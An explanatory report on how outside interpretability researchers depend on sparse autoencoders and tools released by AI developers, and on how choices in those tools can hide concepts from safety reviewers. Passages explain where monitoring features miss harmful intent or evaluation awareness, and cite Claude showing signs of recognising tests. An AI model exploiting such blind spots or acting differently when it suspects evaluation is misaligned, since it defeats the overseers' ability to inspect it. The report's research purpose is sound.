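# Outside researchers' dependence on interpretability tools and artifacts released by AI developers

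## What do AI developers release, and why do outside researchers rely on it?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Much of this work happens at the companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Academics, nonprofits, startups and hobbyists also study these models without working for the companies that built them. These outside researchers seldom start from scratch. They usually download a model that a developer has published, and often the tools for examining it as well. An artifact is any finished research product that others can download and use, such as a model's parameters, a trained analysis tool or a dataset.

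Since 2024, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba have all released interpretability artifacts. The releases made possible research that few universities could have paid for. But outside researchers who want to check a developer's claims may end up using tools that a developer designed, and a fault in those tools can carry over into the check.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

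A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report that Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation. A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". At one token per word, Gemma 2 2B computes nearly half a million activation numbers for this prompt before it answers.

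The model has to represent somewhere in those numbers that Dallas is in Texas. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as Texas. The further an activation points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that in practice neurons are active for many unrelated features, rather than each concept having its own neuron, as researchers once hoped. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm because few concepts come up at once. For example, a model rarely needs the concepts of relativity and eggs at the same time.

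Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that the field misread its standard examples of tangled neurons and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, though Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, outside researchers will need little beyond the model itself, and the tools that developers train to untangle activations will matter much less.

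The main such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two equations, where x is the activation:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first equation gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second adds up the remaining, or active, features, each weighted by its score, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The dictionary has to be much longer than the activation. The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Cho and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B hold 16,384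 features per layer, about seven for every number in the activation.

The SAE is trained without a list of concepts, so its features have no names. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly and work out what they have in common. When there are millions of features, researchers usually have a language model do this and write a short description of each one, called an auto-interpretation label.

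A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates a step of the model's computation rather than describing what is present at one point in the model. Each layer contains a block called the MLP, which transforms each token's activation separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, again using only a few features. If researchers hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, the direct influence of one transcoder feature on another becomes linear and easy to calculate. A program can then use these influences to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

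For the Dallas prompt, the graph suggests a path from Dallas to Texas to "capital" to Austin. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes how to test this path by turning features up or down while the model runs. Suppressing the Texas features produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" features produced "Texas". Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin considers this strong evidence for the proposed path, though not proof.

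All of these methods need the model's weights, the parameters set during training. To read an activation, a researcher has to run the model on a machine where they can inspect its internal computation. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Outside researchers can use a closed model such as Claude only through a website or programming interface, which returns text but not the computation that produced it.

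Releasing a model's weights still leaves out much of the information about how it was made. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered them hardly "open", because OpenAI withheld the training data and methods behind its most advanced systems. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the two models' training text as mostly English, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. That description is not enough to retrace how the models came to be the way they are.

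### The main releases, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on 31 July 2024. The SAEs cover every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They have over 30 million features in total, though Google DeepMind said many probably overlap. The company said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research.

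On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library for producing attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in the company's fellowship programme, and the web interface to Decode Research, the group behind the website Neuronpedia. The first published examples used Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, so anyone who tried Anthropic's method on Gemma relied on both developers. Decode Research has since taken over the library.

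Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3, in five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets others reuse and adapt the material if they give credit. The Google DeepMind team had by then deprioritised its own fundamental research on SAEs.

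OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero and each neuron has only a few dozen connections, rather than trying to untangle an ordinary model (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). It presented the work in November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. Neuronpedia hosts a version trained on Python code, which its *CircuitGPT-Python* page dates to February 2026. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) warned that nobody had fully validated the hosted version and advised caution in using it for research.

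Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026 and a technical report in May. The report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), describes 14 groups of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, covering every layer of each model. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens sampled from the private data it had used to train the models.

Qwen's terms are less simple than Google DeepMind's. Qwen lists the licence as "other" and supplies its own text. A caution on one Qwen model card prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research. It also forbids generating harmful content, and anyone who violates it automatically loses authorisation. Safety researchers often steer a model into bad behaviour on purpose to see how it happens. The exemption for scientific research probably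 covers them, but Alibaba, as the project's owner, reserves the right of final interpretation.

Anthropic made two further releases in 2026. The first, on 7 May, was the natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into English text. One copy of the language model writes a description of the activation, a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) came with training code and trained autoencoders for open models. Neuronpedia hosts the ones for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

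On 6 July Anthropic published code for the Jacobian lens, a method that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Outside researchers cannot repeat this experiment on Claude, but Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page uses the same question with an open Qwen model.

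### What a complete set of tools costs

Outside researchers rely on these tools in large part because making them takes so many resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill 5,500 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. The project also trained over 1 trillion parameters in total, more than 37 times as many as in the largest Gemma 3 model the tools examine. The company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

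The totals are so large because Google DeepMind trained thousands of separate networks. In every layer, it trained SAEs at three different points, each with two dictionary sizes and two levels of L0. It also trained transcoders in the same sizes and levels, with and without an additional linear connection. That makes 20 networks per layer across ten models, most of which have dozens of layers, and the team trained extra variants at selected depths. The first Gemma Scope was smaller, but it still used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. It also filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, roughly a fifth of what its successor needed.

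Even a less resource-intensive recipe takes substantial resources when it covers this many models and layers. Qwen3-8B, one of the seven models that Qwen-Scope covers, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Saving the activations from all its layers for half a billion tokens, the amount of text Alibaba used, would take about 150 terabytes at two bytes per number.

Outside researchers can still afford some interpretability work. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that full SAE suites are costly compared with two older techniques, probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen property in a model's activations. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. A student with a single graphics card can use both techniques, but both require deciding beforehand what to look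 for. With a ready-made SAE, researchers can also find features that nobody had thought to look for, which is a large part of its appeal.

### How widely outside researchers use the releases

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by model family or by tool. Download figures do not provide this information either. Hugging Face, where researchers commonly download models, does not track downloads for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page, according to a notice there. The evidence on use is therefore indirect and comes mostly from what researchers choose to study and from the website where they meet.

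Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts features, labels and attribution graphs for open-weight models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Anthropic and philanthropic organisations such as Open Philanthropy. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, read the texts that activate each one, and turn features up or down in a running model without having to run the model themselves. In October 2026, seven of its nine most prominently featured releases came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Anthropic's fellowship programme. About three quarters of the roughly forty models it listed were versions of Gemma or Qwen.

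Front-page placement doesn't measure use, and most of the SAEs below the featured row come from outsiders. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team made the Llama Scope SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Andy Arditi trained SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss. David Chanin, who maintains a popular open-source library for SAEs, trained a set for Gemma 4, the successor to the family that Gemma Scope 2 covers. So outsiders have sometimes supplied SAEs for models whose developers published none.

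A July 2026 study by Cho and colleagues at Holistic AI and University College London illustrates how researchers use these collections. It analysed 3.9 million features in six models, taking every feature ready-made from Neuronpedia. Three of the six were Gemma models with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which supplied about 1.5 million of the features. For such a study, Gemma Scope is more an object of study than a tool, and because other laboratories have the same dictionaries, results are easy to compare. The results also depend on the choice of dictionary. The study found that, even on the same underlying model, the effect of deleting a feature varied with the family of SAEs that had supplied it.

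Teaching materials also rely on developers' releases. ARENA is a training course for people who want to work in AI safety research, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says in a footnote that the course will switch its exercises from the 2024 Gemma Scope models to the new ones. Many newcomers will therefore first encounter an SAE as a download from Google. They can still examine developers' work critically. Lin and colleagues describe a learner on the ARENA curriculum, Zach Goldfine, who built a system for replicating interpretability papers. He used it to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts across six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

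The circuit-tracing library now works with more than the two models Anthropic started with. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists support for Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b and all sizes of Gemma 3. The main tutorial runs on the free graphics processors available through Google Colab. Some outside users have also rebuilt parts of the tool. Researchers at Meta have trained their own transcoders for it, and the OpenMOSS team extended the method to cover attention, which the original leaves out.

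### Convenience, cost and the lack of any alternative

How much a researcher depends on a developer varies with the question under study. In many projects, researchers rely on developers for convenience. Kroonen (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for one layer of that model in about four hours on a single consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090, using about 50 million tokens of public text. A researcher who needs one layer could do the same, but downloading a finished SAE saves an afternoon. An SAE on Neuronpedia also comes with labels, sample texts, steering controls and other people's results for comparison. If the developer's SAE looked suspect, the researcher could easily train another to check it against.

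When research needs many layers, a larger model or a more demanding tool, building a substitute for a developer's release is possible in principle but too expensive for most outsiders. They can reduce the cost by narrowing the job. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, for instance, covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, but its SAEs were trained only on programming text, with 110 million tokens for each layer. Such a suite may work well for studying how the model writes code, but it is a doubtful guide to how the model handles a request for medical advice.

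A cross-layer transcoder is a version of the transcoder that models all the layers together, and its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Even Google DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Training a natural language autoencoder requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and reading a single activation means generating hundreds of tokens, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An academic who wants to try the method on Llama 3.3 70B will in practice use the version that Anthropic trained. Neuronpedia offers it with a limit of 120 explanation requests an hour for each user, and users can apply for higher limits (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

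Pooling effort helps to some extent. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and the open research group EleutherAI collaborated to develop and compare eleven transcoder designs, dividing the work among four teams. Lin thought a single team would have found that breadth burdensome. Collaborating gave outsiders a say in the design of the tools, which downloading them does not, although two of the five organisations were AI developers whose methods were being compared.

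Outside researchers cannot realistically replace a particular model's weights or a developer's private training data. Someone who distrusts Google can study Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, but will learn about Olmo 3 rather than Gemma. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs for the pretrained Gemma 3 models on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, and the Qwen team also used in-house data. An outsider who wants to know how much that choice affected the SAEs has to substitute public text, as Kroonen did, and then cannot tell whether a difference in the features comes from the text or from something else in the training.

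Outside researchers depend most on developers when a claim concerns a closed model. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders on Claude and reported signs that the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, against fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoders' explanations can be wrong and says it tries to corroborate them with independent methods before fully trusting them. An outside researcher can apply the released code to Gemma 3 27B and measure how often the explanations of that model contain made-up details. But recomputing the 26% figure would require Claude's activations, which only Anthropic can provide.

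## What choices does a released sparse autoencoder carry with it?

A released sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a file of trained numbers. To produce it, a developer decides which text to run through the model, where in the model to record activations, how many features to allow and how many can be active at once. A user who disagrees with one of these decisions can sometimes pick a different SAE from the same suite, but otherwise has to train a new one. Google DeepMind published most of its training method for Gemma Scope 2, so outsiders can trace its decisions. The first Gemma Scope and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope show where a developer could have decided differently.

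### From activation to reconstruction

For an activation x, the encoder's scores are z = W_enc x + b_enc, and a feature's score is roughly how far x points in that feature's direction. A selection rule then decides which scores count. Three rules are in common use:

- ReLU keeps every positive score: f_i = max(0, z_i).
- TopK keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds that feature's own threshold: f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0.

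ReLU alone would leave far too many features active, so developers combine it with an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the scores. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the penalty also shrinks the scores of the features that remain active. Alibaba chose TopK with k set to 50 or 100, which gives a simple text and a complicated one the same number of active features. Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for both of its suites. Training sets JumpReLU's thresholds, and the number of active features can vary from token to token.

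The decoder computes the reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and Google DeepMind rescales every column to length one after each training update. Training then lowers a loss, which for the first Gemma Scope was

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. The coefficient λ sets how much error an additional feature has to remove to be worth activating. With this loss a developer picks λ and finds out afterwards what average number of active features, or L0, it produces. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind instead chose a target L* and replaced the second term with

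λ (2/L*) (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

This makes the penalty for one more active feature depend on how many are already active. With a target of 20, the twenty-first feature adds 0.1λ to the loss and the thirty-first adds 2.1λ. Training therefore discourages extra features most strongly on tokens where many concepts are present at once, and the autoencoder is most likely to leave out a faint concept on those tokens.

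### A concept below the threshold

Suppose an activation consists of 0.9 of feature A plus 0.4 of feature B, where A and B are directions of length one at right angles to each other. The encoder correctly scores them at 0.9 and 0.4, but each feature has a threshold of 0.5, so the SAE keeps A and sets B to zero. The activation's squared length is 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97, and the missing part's is 0.4² = 0.16. The SAE therefore leaves 0.16/0.97, or 16.5%, of the squared length unexplained.

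*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that four Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B left between 18% and 24% of the variance unexplained. A reconstruction of that quality would not alarm anyone. But suppose an activation represents both chemistry and an intention to cause harm, and the list of active features includes only chemistry. A reviewer who reads that list will not see the harmful intention.

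Training can produce this outcome even when it works as intended. Under the first Gemma Scope's loss, dropping B adds 0.16 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, so dropping B lowers the total loss whenever λ is above 0.16. Reconstruction error depends on the size of what is missing, not its meaning, and a concept with a small activation can still change what the model does.

Google DeepMind partly addressed this in Gemma Scope 2. After ordinary training, it finetuned a small number of the SAEs with a different loss:

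L = (‖x − x̂‖² + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)

KL measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The developer sets its weight with β, and α rescales it to the size of the reconstruction error. With this loss, the autoencoder is more likely to keep B if losing it would change the model's predictions. But the loss is still an average over the training text, so a concept that matters only in rare situations contributes little to it.

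Other selection rules treat the same activation differently. TopK keeps both features if k is 2 and drops B if k is 1. ReLU with an L1 penalty of 0.2 per unit of score keeps both but understates their strength, because the loss is lowest at scores of 0.8 and 0.3.

Users have some protection. The encoder's weights are public, so anyone who suspects B can read its score of 0.4 before the threshold removes it. Users can also choose an SAE with a higher L0. Google DeepMind labels the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs "small" (10 to 20 active features), "medium" (30 to 60) or "big" (up to 150), and suggests medium for most people who want to find the features behind a behaviour. For the 16,000-feature SAE at layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, Delisle and Tan measured unexplained variance of 16.6% at the small setting and 12.4% at medium.

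Allowing more active features can also make an SAE worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data built from known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of those features when k, the number of active features, was 20, but only 23.4% when k was 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and it probably differs from token to token.

The cutoff also makes the list of active features unstable. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off one active feature changed which features the SAE at the next layer selected. A feature missing from a reviewer's list may have fallen just short of the cutoff.

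### Training text, layers and sites

The features that an SAE learns depend on the text that the developer runs through the model. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind ran Gemma 2 models on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. When it tested the SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a public text collection, they did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. The team suspected that this was because the training text was mostly English. A reviewer who wants to know whether Gemma 2 handles dangerous requests differently in Finnish would be using these SAEs where they work least well.

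Gemma Scope 2 removed the mismatch between generations by using text from the distribution of Gemma 3's own pretraining data. It is unclear whether that also fixed the weakness in other languages, because the main evaluations in its technical paper again use text from the training distribution and do not report results separately by language. Alibaba used half a billion tokens, far fewer than the 4 to 16 billion used for each SAE in the first Gemma Scope, and *Qwen-Scope* does not give the mix of languages or subjects.

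An SAE trained on a general sample of text captures rare concepts worst, because a feature that is useful once in ten million tokens hardly lowers the average error. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling improves access to such concepts. Much of what safety reviewers look for is rare in ordinary text, so a general-purpose SAE is a questionable choice for their work even when its average error is low.

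Matching the developer's text exactly may not be the best policy either. According to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Cho and co-authors argued in 2025 that text from outside sources can be partly foreign to the model, and found that their SAEs agreed better across training runs when trained on text the model itself generated. An outsider with an open-weight model can produce such text without the developer's private data.

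Developers also choose where in each layer to record activations. A layer's attention and MLP blocks both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. The two Gemma suites include SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* includes them only for the residual stream. Its users can see that a concept is present after layer 20, but they can't tell from the released SAEs whether attention brought it from another token or the MLP computed it there.

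Even a suite that covers every layer may cover some better than others. The first Gemma Scope included only three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Gemma Scope 2 covers all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, but offers the medium L0 setting at only four depths (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53). Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card also recommends the four selected depths unless users are tracing full circuits. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a concept that appears at layer 45 will often still be visible at layer 53. But if a layer in between has erased it, a user who follows this advice will miss it.

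### Excluded tokens and very large activations

A few of a language model's activations have extremely large values, often at the first token of a text. Later layers attend heavily to these positions, which researchers call attention sinks. The large values cause problems for SAE training because the loss squares the error. If one activation is a hundred times as long as the others, the same percentage error adds ten thousand times as much to the loss.

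Google DeepMind dealt with this by leaving out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text and the padding added to short texts. How well this works depends on the model. Delisle and Tan measured what share of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. This share is high when huge values dominate. Dropping the special tokens reduced it from 77% to 15% in Gemma 2 2B, but it stayed above 99% in Qwen2.5 7B.

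That result makes Alibaba's approach look sensible. The Qwen team filtered activations by size instead of token type, and reported that the outliers came mostly from the first tokens of sequences in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. But it did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried three guesses, at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length of an activation. For one SAE at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the error on all tokens was 102% of the variance, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Each cutoff removed 0.8% of the tokens and reduced the error to 24%.

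At layer 30, a late layer, the guessed cutoff affected the result. The highest cutoff removed no tokens, and the same type of SAE left 7% of the variance unexplained. The two lower cutoffs again removed about 0.8% of tokens, and the unexplained variance rose to 28%. The 7% is misleadingly low because the SAE reconstructs the huge activations well at this layer, and they dominate the average. A user who does not know Alibaba's cutoff cannot tell which tokens the SAE was meant to handle.

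Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with and without a size filter on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The two kinds performed about equally well on ordinary tokens, leaving 9.3% and 9.4% of the variance unexplained. When the researchers replaced the model's activations at every token with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's next-token loss was 4.11 with the standard SAE and 5.32 with the filtered one. The filter is therefore harmless as long as users don't replace the largest activations, which they can avoid only if they know about the filter.

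Leaving out special tokens has not fully solved the problem for Gemma 3. In the Gemma 3 1B SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, the share of variance left unexplained was typically 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as overall. One medium SAE at layer 13 had an error of 12% overall and 27% outside the dominant direction. A comparable SAE from the first Gemma Scope, for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, had errors of 21% and 26%. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but most of the newer suite's apparent advantage in this case disappears when the dominant direction is excluded.

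An SAE that never trained on start or end tokens has no features fitted to what the model computes at those positions. If a reviewer runs the SAE there anyway, it will return active features that look like any others, even though they mean little.

### Dictionary width and absorption

A wider dictionary has room for more features and reconstructs activations better at the same L0. Dictionaries in both Gemma Scope releases range from about 16,000 features to a million, and Qwen-Scope's range from 32,000 to 128,000. For the two mixture-of-experts models in Qwen-Scope, the narrow SAEs have a k of 50 and the wide ones have a k of 100, so users who see a difference between them cannot tell whether width or k caused it.

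One feature in a narrow dictionary often becomes several specialised ones in a wider dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting, so additional width does not always add new concepts. A reviewer who looks for a single "deception" feature in a million-feature dictionary may find only a feature for deception in card games and another for deception in spy novels.

Absorption is harder to notice, and the loss function explains why it happens. Suppose the model represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each of length one and at right angles. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this perfectly with two active features and a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But an SAE whose dog feature points halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, with one active feature and a penalty of λ. Training favours the lower penalty, which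 produces an animal feature that is active for cats, horses and sheep but not for dogs.

A safety reviewer could meet the same pattern in a feature that represents requests for dangerous information. The feature might activate on requests about poisons and hacking but not explosives, because a separate explosives feature had absorbed the general concept. The reviewer would not see this gap in the texts that activate the feature most. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that when either splitting or absorption occurs, a researcher cannot treat an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

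Google DeepMind took no particular measure against absorption in the first Gemma Scope. For the second it added a version of the Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls. In its usual form, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, for increasing values of m. The smallest dictionary may contain the animal feature but no dog feature. If the animal feature were inactive for dogs, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct them badly, so training keeps the animal feature general. The main text of the technical paper does not give the formula Google DeepMind used or the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

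Google DeepMind describes Matryoshka training as a way to find more useful concepts and resolve flaws. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a post that accompanied a set of such SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, warns of a drawback called hedging, in which a feature in a dictionary that is too narrow picks up part of a related concept. The post reports that hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions in toy models. The small inner dictionaries that prevent absorption are also the most exposed to hedging. The technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

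### Features that are active too often

The first Gemma Scope contained a cluster of features active on a very large share of tokens. These features are hard to describe because the texts that activate them have little in common. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added a penalty on frequently active features and reported that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens in its residual-stream SAEs.

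This makes the dictionary tidier, but some frequent features may have represented something real. Delisle and Tan cite *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun et al., 2025), which found pairs of frequent features in the first Gemma Scope that point opposite ways along the dominant direction of the activations. Such a pair could track a quantity that the model represents on every token, with one feature for high values and the other for low ones.

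The penalty on frequently active features is more likely to hide a model's permanent traits than its temporary ones. For example, a chat model might represent throughout every conversation that it is an AI assistant talking to a user. A single feature for this would be active on nearly all chat text, so the penalty would push training to split it up or move it into the decoder's constant offset, b_dec. Either way, it would no longer appear as one item in a list of features. A state that arises only in some conversations, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test, would probably be active less than 10% of the time, so its feature would survive.

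### Chat models and their base versions

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Safety reviewers usually care about the assistant, but most SAEs in the first Gemma Scope were trained on base models. The exceptions covered three layers of the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B. To train them, Google DeepMind put chat markers around ordinary pretraining documents, so the SAEs learned from the assistant's activations on web pages rather than on real conversations.

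Google DeepMind tested whether this mattered by running the base-model SAEs on the chat model's answers. These SAEs disturbed the chat model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did, but had higher reconstruction error. The team suggested that chat training may mostly change how strongly the model uses existing features, while adding some new ones that have little effect on next-token predictions. Those new features could include the ones that interest a reviewer most, since refusals and the assistant's persona come largely from chat training.

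The Gemma Scope 2 team made a chat version of every SAE by finetuning the base-model SAEs, using prompts from two public 2023 datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and answers written by Gemma 3. Finetuning saved computation compared with training from scratch and made the two versions easy to compare. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had indicated that few features need replacing in such a transfer.

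Starting from base features could still bias the result towards them. The team also initialised the multi-layer tools in the same suite from finished SAEs, and after training, the features of those tools were still fairly similar to the ones they had started with. Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that the starting features were good approximations, but the same similarity would appear if training tended to settle near its starting point. Only a chat SAE trained from scratch could separate the two explanations.

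The choice of prompts also matters. Both datasets consist of people talking to chatbots, so an SAE tuned on them has had little exposure to a model that works for hours as a coding agent. Qwen-Scope offers less for studying assistants, because six of its seven models are base models and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, comes only in its instruction-tuned form. Users therefore cannot use the suite's SAEs to compare any model before and after chat training.

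### What the developers disclosed and what they later repaired

The developers published most of these choices. Google DeepMind gave the learning rate, batch size, initialisation and other settings for both Gemma suites, and also reported the poor Europarl result and the leftover frequent features. Alibaba's description is shorter but includes the weight (1/32) of an additional loss term that reduces the number of features that never activate.

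| Choice | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Training text | Gemma 1 distribution, for Gemma 2 models | Gemma 3 distribution, for Gemma 3 models | Qwen's private pretraining data |
| Sites in each layer | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Left out of training | Start, end and padding tokens | Start, end and padding tokens | Unusually large activations |
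| Frequent features | No specific penalty | Penalty | No penalty described |
| Absorption | No specific measure | Matryoshka loss | No measure described |
| Chat models | Three layers of one model | All five sizes | One of seven models |
| Not disclosed | The text itself | The text itself; the exact Matryoshka loss | The text itself; the size cutoff |

The changes between the two Gemma suites show that a developer can fix a known fault, but they do not help anyone still using the older suite. Gemma 2 users who want SAEs trained with the Matryoshka loss must get them from outside Google DeepMind. Alibaba could fill the most awkward gap in Qwen-Scope by publishing one number.

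### Random seeds

An SAE also depends on the random numbers that training starts from, though these are not really a decision. A different starting seed can lead to a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, varying just the seed. The runs shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

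SAEs trained with different seeds tend to agree more when their dictionaries are small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds and found matches for 91.8% of features at a width of 512, but 54.5% at a width of 32,768. The dictionaries Google recommends for Gemma Scope 2 are at least twice as wide as the larger of these.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see how often individual features reappeared across runs. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few fell in between.

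The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, but the SAEs divided it into different features.

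That is reassuring for a reviewer who relies on the whole dictionary, but less so for one who looks only at the few most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five models with very large activations, including GPT-2, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features failed to reappear in another run. Of 50 features picked at random, only 19 to 27 would have failed to reappear. Across the whole dictionary, important features were slightly more likely to reappear. This pattern reversed only at the top of the ranking, so the findings are compatible.

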